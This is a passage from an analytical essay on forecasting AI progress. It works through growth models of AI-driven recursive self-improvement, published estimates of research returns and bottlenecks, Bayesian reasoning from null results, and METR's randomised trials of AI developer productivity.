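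The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has just produced something surprising. Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with a closely related rule by the physicist J. Richard Gott. They add that it should not be applied to the height of an S-curve, since most points on the curve lie near the bottom or the top. However, Alexander intends the rule only as a default, and it sensibly requires anyone who expects a trend to end next year to give a reason.

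### Plateaus called too early and exponentials that ended

Alexander's two main precedents are the growth of solar power and the fall in birth rates, which forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted would level off. He notes that South Korea's birth rate may finally have stopped falling in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

Sandberg and colleagues add examples in which forecasters had good reason to expect a limit. Oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasts repeatedly put the world peak in the near future, but production kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study that used a logistic model predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

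Processor clock speeds are a counterexample. Intel's chips ran at about 5 megahertz in the late 1970s and passed 3 gigahertz in the early 2000s, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Then engineers could no longer raise the speed without making the chips too hot. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz, which is one doubling instead of the eight or so that the earlier trend would have produced. After 25 years of growth, Alexander's rule would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at 7%, but an engineer who measured the heat could have made a better forecast.

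Computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because designers used the additional transistors to run several processors side by side. A forecast of clock speeds would have been badly wrong, much more so than a forecast of total computing power. The AI equivalent would be for gains from larger training runs to stall while longer reasoning or better tools continue to raise time horizons.

Lists of famous mistakes cannot show which kind is more common, because writers choose the examples that suit them. Farmer and Lafond's test is fairer because it counts every forecast the data allowed, and its results support extending the trend for about a decade, with wide margins of error. But they first removed 13 of the 66 technologies because these had shown no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start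 would not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results probably make extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is.

### One, three and ten years ahead

The invented curves in the next table all start at the same time horizon, double it in about four months, and then follow different formulas. The figures are multiples of the starting horizon.

| Curve | After one year | After three years | After ten years |
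|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 6.7 | 106 | 24,000 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 100 times the starting horizon | 7.5 | 84 | 100 |
| Exponential | 8 | 512 | 1.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10 | 3.8 million | No value: the formula reaches infinity after 40 months |

Over one year, the choice of curve hardly matters. The forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, while the uncertainty band for a technology as volatile as DNA sequencing is a factor of 2.4 in either direction. The recent trend is a reasonable guide for a year, provided inputs keep growing. An S-curve gives a clearly different forecast only if its ceiling is close, and a ceiling estimated by fitting the curve is poor evidence that it is.

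After three years, the exponential's band runs from about 60 to 4,400 times the starting horizon. The power law and the S-curve both fall inside it, so someone who extends the exponential should not be surprised by a marked slowdown. The hyperbolic curve lies far above the band. Forecasting that much growth requires evidence that AI is shortening the time each doubling takes, which the curve of past horizons can't provide. To forecast the S-curve's ceiling, a forecaster would have to identify a limit on chips, power, money, data or method that would take effect within three years.

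Ten years out, the formulas no longer describe anything measurable. The exponential grows from 16 hours to 17 billion hours, or more than eight million years of one person's work, and nobody could time people on such tasks. The compute behind it would also cost trillions of dollars unless prices fell much faster than before. Growth must slow eventually, as an S-curve assumes, but we can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is 100 times today's horizon or a million times. A forecast for the 2030s has to be based on the inputs, and above all on how much research AI systems can take over before those inputs run short.

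## Does self-improvement outrun diminishing returns?

Once AI systems do the research, better software has the effect of adding researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. People who expect runaway progress and people who doubt it mostly weigh these effects with the same equation, adapted from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. They disagree about which numbers to put into it and about what it leaves out.

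### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency and R the research input at any one time. With a constant k, the model is:

growth rate of A = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas run out. At β = 0.5, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles.

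While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire and spend. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to A on fixed hardware, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

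Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.32 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 6 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 23.5 years |
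| Time for infinitely many doublings | 7.5 years | Infinite | Infinite |

When r is 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into about 15 times the length of the first. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. The acceleration is gentle for years, and most of the improvement comes near the end, where the formula is least reliable.

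Progress can still be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose automation multiplies research input a hundredfold overnight. With λ = 0.6, the growth rate jumps 16-fold, whatever the value of β. If β = 1, the growth rate then declines, but it doesn't return to its old level until A has risen a thousandfold, which takes about a year and a half if A was doubling every six months before. So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down after the initial jump, while the size of that jump depends on how much research input automation adds.

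### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), the best-known evidence on diminishing returns, found that research effort is rising in many industries while each researcher achieves less. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

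That finding is compatible with an r well above 1. An 18-fold increase in research effort is 4.2 doublings. If density doubled every two years for about 40 years, it doubled some 20 times, which makes r nearly 5. Even though ideas became harder to find, the formula implies that progress would still have accelerated if chips had done all the research. Returns diminish whenever β is above zero, but progress under full automation slows only if β exceeds λ.

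The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied this kind of analysis to AI in 2026. They found that progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with chips, the strength of that conclusion depends on how much harder ideas are getting to find.

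*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures needed to estimate r for AI software. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, but this covers only the first stage of training. Its later estimate for all stages is tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found gains of only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

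Research input is harder to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input tripled each year. On that assumption, r is 1 with the threefold gain in efficiency and 2.1 with the tenfold gain. With the lower estimates, r is 0.4 and 0.8.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, gives an even wider range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median implies runaway progress, but much of the range does not.

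Newer data might lower these estimates. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the agents' work counts as research input, that input may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. r would then be lower than the older figures suggest, unless efficiency growth has sped up to match.

### The strength of today's loop

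Since people still lead most AI research, r alone can't show whether the present loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by two other quantities:

loop strength = r × (rise in research productivity per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of ln A)

If the product of these terms is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if staff, chips and data stopped growing. They set r at 1. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of points the index rises when training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as the equivalent increase in compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

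For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

The threshold moves with r, however, as the next table shows. It keeps the other assumptions and varies only the yearly gain in efficiency.

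| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Rise in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, 9% would be enough, and the loop would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also describes only people's own work, while research needs compute too. With Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, quadrupling labour raises the pace of research only 2.1-fold. That is less than 5% a point, below every threshold in the table.

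An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to matter more, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's polls suggest a threefold rise in self-reported productivity between March and October 2026. That rise works out to 7% per point at the pace of Anthropic's own index and about 13% at the pace of the public index. Both are below 15%, but the polls are informal and too weak to show much about the trend.

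### From eightfold code to research output

Kwa's finding that coding agents have more than doubled output per researcher comes from a short calculation of July 2026, based on the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported. If researchers spent a share s of their time on coding before they had AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the standard economic formula gives:

uplift = 8^s

Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, which gives an uplift of 2.8.

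Kwa's other models give similar results. If more code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would cut their coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have to write it 23 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a close substitute for other work, they would spend 95% of their time on it and write it 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of 3.1. The estimates are close because the increase in code, a factor of 8, is near e² (about 7.4), where the effect of substitution almost cancels out.

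The estimate depends more on how much the new code is worth. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers' code changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

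Kwa also worries about code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. He guesses that such code could be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may simply enjoy producing it, and their own impressions of how much AI helps are unreliable, since developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But even a 1.3-fold speed-up in the rest of the job would raise the main estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

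Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5. With the labour weight of 0.55, that speeds up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.7. METR's claims that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase would imply a similar speed-up from AI, if they are right. The agreement is modest evidence for both estimates, since Kwa's figures come from the spring and METR's from October.

### Experiments, data and judgement

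Between a researcher's output and the pace of progress lie all the things AI has not made faster. Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate the benefit of speeding up one part of a program, gives the most pessimistic version:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how much faster it gets. If the work behind 55% of progress becomes 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or 2.0. Even infinitely fast work on that 55% would give only 2.2. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in October, so their polls could be accurate even if the company's overall pace only doubled.

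Amdahl's law, which gives 2.0, assumes that no amount of extra labour can make up for slow experiments. Greenblatt's formula allows some substitution, for example when researchers think harder about which experiments to run. It gives 12^0.55, or 3.9, and has no upper limit. The two results differ only because the formulas make different assumptions about how far labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can substitute for compute, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One obstacle is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful experiments each year, and extra labour helps less and less. This matters because experiments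 already take most of the research compute. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024.

Bottlenecks also change the condition for a runaway. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), long-run growth in research capacity is limited by the slower of two processes, the growth of effective compute and the shrinking of the share of tasks that only people can do. If a 1% gain in A eventually raises research capacity by only 0.5%, an apparent r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. Under Greenblatt's weights, a runaway on fixed hardware would require r to exceed about 1.8, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

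Training compute may also limit the loop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some discoveries may pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only until they match the available training compute. In that case, if developers stopped adding compute, capability would reach a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers they had.

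The evidence on data is more mixed. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad text seems to give a one-time boost, but developers can keep producing new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could design many of them. AI's research judgement also seems to be improving. When Anthropic compared Claude models' research decisions with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

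Improving only some parts of the work would speed up progress only temporarily. If training has two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total compute needed halves and then stops falling. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's computing power can become at most twice as efficient.

Money can ease several of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of other research, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads quickly enough. The result is compatible with a low r on fixed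 hardware, because their model lets hardware and other inputs grow.

### Generation time

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the growth model reaches infinity too easily. The model treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build a system and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

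Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. After two years A has risen about 33,000-fold, and if the pattern continued it would eventually outgrow any exponential. But as long as the generation time stays fixed, A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each added a finite amount.

Self-improvement can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many generations fit into the time before it. In a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This gives hyperbolic growth, and if the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years. But the generations have to shrink quickly enough. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4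 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. Even small gains per generation can lead to infinity if the generations shrink fast enough and the gains add up without limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations can approach zero. A successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades to design, and a better first stage of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding program in seconds, but the benefits would soon run out without a better model. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the generations, settle at a faster exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and finally level off.

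With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, doublings take three months or less from the eleventh onwards. If a generation can't take less than three months, growth can still speed up, because each generation can bring more than one doubling. But growth no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord also points out that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because stronger growth later can offset weak growth earlier. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, A would stay finite on every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a runaway to infinity. A loop strength above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration now, but only limited evidence of where it will end. Ord doesn't think this makes fast progress safe. Even a one-off tenfold speed-up in research would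 bring a decade's progress every year.

### Four verdicts

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. To show that autonomy is still far off, he notes that OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's records, Claude helps with or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

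Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger. For the loop to sustain itself, their 9% a point would have to rise by a factor of less than two, a much smaller gap than Naam's. Most of the difference could come from how much research output is attributed to AI. Kwa's uplift of 2.5, weighted for labour's share of research, comes to about 3% a point over the same 16 points. At that rate, the loop would have to be five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

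In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part. The two co-authors who wrote the note find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The researcher Nathan Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors but friction uses up part of every gain. In the growth model, these losses would show up as a low λ if additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work, or as bottlenecks that more agents can't relieve. Lambert can therefore accept that AI already speeds up research and still expect no runaway improvement.

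*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* gives about 60% odds to explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by well over 10% a year. It argues mainly that current trends would be enough, including training compute that grows about fivefold a year. This forecast doesn't require r to be above 1, because the amount of hardware keeps growing, but someone has to keep paying for that hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues for the software loop and says that evidence from the past five years gives much stronger support to an argument that was once purely theoretical.

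The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that computers can check results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, where AI has improved extremely quickly. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), Hanson doubts that strength in mathematics and coding carries over to most other jobs. He would expect total pay for programmers to have risen if AI had made them much more productive, and observes that it has not noticeably done so. Even if he is right, the software loop could still accelerate, since it needs only the abilities used in AI research, but the wider economy would then change much less than the software.

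| View | Main assumption | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Naam: the loop is five to ten times too weak | Better models add little to total research output | Each new ECI point raises research output by 10% or more |
| Lambert: friction prevents a runaway | Losses remain large as developers add agents | Ten times as many agents produce nearly ten times the progress |
| Cunningham and colleagues: not yet self-sustaining | r is about 1 | Efficiency has recently grown twice as fast as research input |
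| Runaway | Researchers' labour limits progress more than compute or data | Far more AI labour on the same chips barely speeds progress up |

Developers could supply most of these measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

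Doubling the labour is too small a change to settle the argument about bottlenecks. With labour accounting for 55% of progress, doubling it raises the pace by 46% under Greenblatt's formula and by 38% under Amdahl's, and no manager can tell these apart. Ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 3.5 under Greenblatt's formula and by 2 under Amdahl's. AI labour makes this larger test practical, because a company can give one team ten times as many agents while holding its compute for experiments fixed.

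Outsiders can already study a small version of the loop. In a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, programmers have made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, worth some $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models continue from an already highly optimised record, each with a budget of up to $10,000, which would pay people for about a 4% gain. So far the agents have made only small contributions. Repeating the test from the same starting point with each new model would show how quickly autonomous research is getting cheaper. To see how quickly ideas are running out, researchers could track the human hours behind each successive 1% gain.

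## How much does a lack of evidence for rapid self-improvement prove?

The AI agents in METR's NanoGPT test have contributed little so far, and people who doubt rapid self-improvement can point to many similar disappointments. How much these results prove depends on whether a real effect would have shown up in them. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule, because if seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable, though perhaps only slightly.

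### How far silence should move a belief

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability P before looking for signs of it. Let d be the chance that a sign would be visible by now if the hypothesis were true. Assume also that there are no false alarms, so a false hypothesis never produces the sign. If no sign appears, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives:

new probability = P(1 − d)/(1 − P·d)

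The table applies this to someone who starts at 20%.

| Chance that a real effect would be visible by now | Probability after seeing nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

The philosopher Elliott Sober explains the slogan's appeal with fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, some extinct organism was probably intermediate between them, and a fossil of it would support common ancestry. Failing to find one therefore counts against common ancestry, but only slightly, because few organisms become fossils and people find few of those. If the chance of finding such a fossil were 1% under common ancestry and zero under separate ancestry, the chance of finding none would be 99% under common ancestry and 100% under separate ancestry.

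False alarms weaken the inference further. If a false hypothesis produced the sign half the time, the 2.4% in the table would become 4.8%.

Several null results are also stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose five indicators each had a 30% chance of detecting rapid self-improvement if it were happening, and none did. If the indicators are independent, a 20% belief in rapid self-improvement should fall to 4%. If all five rely on the same released models, together they may be little stronger evidence than one, which would lower the belief only to 15%.

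*The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses a related idea, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's "epistemic coverage". People have good coverage of a subject if their sources would almost always have told them about anything that happened. METR relied on this kind of coverage when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. Opus 4.6 was on public sale, so somebody would probably have noticed if it had. The same argument would fail for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

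Geologists who argue from missing evidence have long had to ask whether the evidence once existed and was destroyed. One argued that a region had never been submerged because submergence would have left abundant traces, and then had to rule out that glaciers had removed them. Brewer, who studies such reasoning, defends it as a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses it depends on. For AI, these include that the tests are hard enough to show rapid improvement and that the best models have been tested.

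### Chau's case from every other field

In *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, Brian Chau makes an unusually bold argument from a lack of evidence. He is responding to people who fear that AI could improve AI research so effectively that progress becomes nearly infinite within weeks. Some of them argue that even a 0.01% chance of this would be worth worrying about, but Chau thinks the chance is far smaller.

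His main evidence is that every research field in human history has reached diminishing returns, with useful discoveries becoming harder to find. Because history is long and the fields are so varied, he thinks this record is enough to put the probability far below 0.01%. He calls the belief that AI will be an exception "AI monotheism", since it treats AI as radically different even from close neighbours such as algorithms, cryptography and hardware.

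The soft version of this belief is that AI provides tools that help human researchers. Chau replies that almost every science does this. Physicists build particle accelerators, biologists use microscopes, and many fields create products whose sales pay for more research.

In the hard version, AI does the research itself. Chau sees no evidence that this is close, and writes that the best systems of the time struggled with menial, cosmetic changes to software. He adds that companies already generate resources and use them to improve themselves, but stop growing once they have exhausted what they do best. His closest example of lasting exponential growth is the American economy, which grows by about 2% a year through diversification and competition, and even that growth has slowed.

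Chau thinks believers in runaway improvement look only at the growing input and assume it will keep turning into output at the same rate. In his view, the returns to self-improvement fall "superexponentially", fast enough to cause a slowdown even if the capacity for self-improvement grows exponentially. He cautions readers against treating his model as the truth and advises them to defer to current and future evidence.

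Some of that evidence has since contradicted his view. Under human supervision, Claude now leads research at Anthropic that goes far beyond cosmetic changes to software.

### The number of fields it would take

The figure of 0.01% can be checked with a standard calculation. Suppose each field independently has a probability p of escaping diminishing returns. The chance that none of n fields escapes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the record allows at 95% confidence:

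p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred fields without an exception give an upper bound of 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. Chau would need about 30,000 comparable fields to lower the bound to 0.01%, and many more to support "far less" than that.

He names only a handful of fields. Even a list of 300 would leave an upper bound of 1%. The fields are also not independent, because they share methods, equipment, funding and often the same people, so 300 fields might amount to a few dozen separate trials.

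The true probability could be much lower than this upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2). For 300 fields that is 0.33%, and reaching 0.01% would take about 10,000 fields. A sceptic can reasonably start with a lower prior, but then much of the support for a low probability that Chau attributes to the historical record would come from the prior.

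Diminishing returns don't rule out runaway growth, as the estimate for computer chips showed. To rule it out, Chau would need to show that ideas get harder to find faster than research capacity grows. His claim that returns fall superexponentially amounts to this, but he gives no measurements to support it.

### Fields run by people

The historical record is still a sensible starting point. Someone who knew only that AI was a research field should expect diminishing returns and consider runaway progress unlikely. Chau is also right about tools. Better microscopes led to discoveries, some of which led to better microscopes, without causing runaway progress in biology. AI's usefulness as a research tool is therefore weak evidence that its own progress will run away.

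But people did the research in all these fields. Unlike a better microscope, which does not add to the number of biologists, more efficient AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If a runaway can begin only when a field's own products take over its research, it could not have happened in any earlier field. For that hypothesis d is close to zero, so even a perfect record of diminishing returns barely lowers the hypothesis's probability.

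Companies are a closer comparison, because they can spend their profits on more researchers. However, they have to recruit from a limited supply of people and can't copy their best ones. Economies also reinvest what they produce, but whether their growth appears to accelerate depends on the starting date. World output grew by far less than 1% a year for most of history and by around 3% a year in the twentieth century. The American slowdown that Chau cites came after this long worldwide acceleration. The acceleration is a precedent for feedback that raises growth over centuries, but not within weeks.

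Doubt about whether AI will behave like earlier fields can easily outweigh the evidence from those fields. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it will and, in that case, accepts Chau's 0.01% chance of a runaway. If they would otherwise put the chance at 10%, their overall probability is about 1%, nearly all of it from the case in which AI behaves differently. To get the total down to 0.02%, they would have to be about 99.9% sure that AI will behave like the earlier fields.

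Chau's low figure is easier to defend for the scenario he had in mind, near-infinite improvement within weeks, because a major training run alone takes months. It is much less informative about a loop that speeds up research over several years.

### Gradual signs and thresholds

Some accounts of self-improvement predict early signs, while others predict almost none until AI reaches a certain level. The LessWrong essay *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* describes the difference with a model from nuclear fission. In fission, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron releases. The chain reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. For AI, k is how much additional intelligence a system can produce with one extra unit of intelligence.

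The essay, written in the early 2020s, argues that k is below 1 because, under scaling laws, each gain takes ever more compute. It adds that the exponents stay nearly constant over many orders of magnitude, which makes a sudden change just above human level unlikely. But scaling laws relate loss to compute and do not measure how much research a model can do. The essay treats the link between lower loss and access to more compute as the main uncertainty, and says that the least is known about AI that improves algorithms.

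A reaction with k below 1 still amplifies what people put in. One starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, measured the growing number of neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and used those measurements to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

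If k for AI research is rising smoothly, progress should speed up noticeably before the loop can sustain itself. Someone who believes k is rising this way has to become less confident if models keep improving but the pace of research does not change.

A threshold can arise even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. For example, a hypothetical research project might have 100 steps and fail if there is a mistake in any of them.

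| Success rate per step | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An observer who counted only completed projects would see almost none when each step succeeds 95% of the time and very many at 99.9%, so the early lack of completions would be little guide to what was coming. Measuring the success rate per step would let the observer see the change approaching, as the physicists in Chicago did.

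A threshold hypothesis can be tested if its supporters name the ability that matters and how much of it is enough. If agents passed that level and research did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The LessWrong essay proposes measuring k in small, safe models, for example by repeatedly training a language model on its own improved output. The essay guesses, with 65% confidence, that returns to this would diminish. Such tests can rule out a threshold within the range of models tested, but applying the result to larger models assumes the point in dispute, that no threshold lies beyond that range.

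A prediction of runaway self-improvement becomes less credible as models improve without it, even if it doesn't specify the level of ability at which the runaway would begin. Suppose someone gives a runaway a 20% chance and thinks it is equally likely to begin at any of ten levels of ability. If AI passes five of those levels without a runaway, their estimate should fall to 11%. They could keep it at 20% only by raising the threshold each time AI passed it, and then no observation could count against their prediction.

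### What the developer trials could detect

The best-known trial that failed to show AI speeding up programming found that it slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. Chance determined whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

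In an earlier trial at Google, by contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*) gave 96 engineers a complex programming task and estimated that three AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Both results may be right. METR's developers chose tasks in code they already knew well, where an assistant may help less, while the Google engineers all did the same assigned task. Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming their estimate would hold for other tools or later dates.

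METR (2026) then reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result was clearly different from no effect.

The table gives rough estimates of each trial's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size. The estimates are based on the published intervals and assume the usual 5% significance level and no bias in the choice of tasks.

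| True reduction in time with AI | 2025 trial | Follow-up, original developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 11% | 38% |
| 20% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| A third | Over 99% | 80% | Over 99% |

On these figures, the 2025 trial would probably have detected a 20% time saving, so it is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 did not greatly speed up experienced developers on familiar code. But someone could expect runaway self-improvement later in the decade without expecting much from those tools, so the trial is poor evidence about whether it will happen.

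The follow-up looks statistically powerful for the new developers, but the assumption of no bias does not hold. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

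A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and four take two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds from the trial the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is 10%. Recruiting thousands more developers like this one would not correct the error.

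Some developers' hours were also hard to record because they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up and gave only very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. It noted that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the bias. But the missing ones may be those that matter most for self-improvement.

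Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they can show a speed-up that didn't happen. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, possibly because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed. If people would report a gain whether or not there was one, the survey does little to show which hypothesis is right.

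### Two rejected papers

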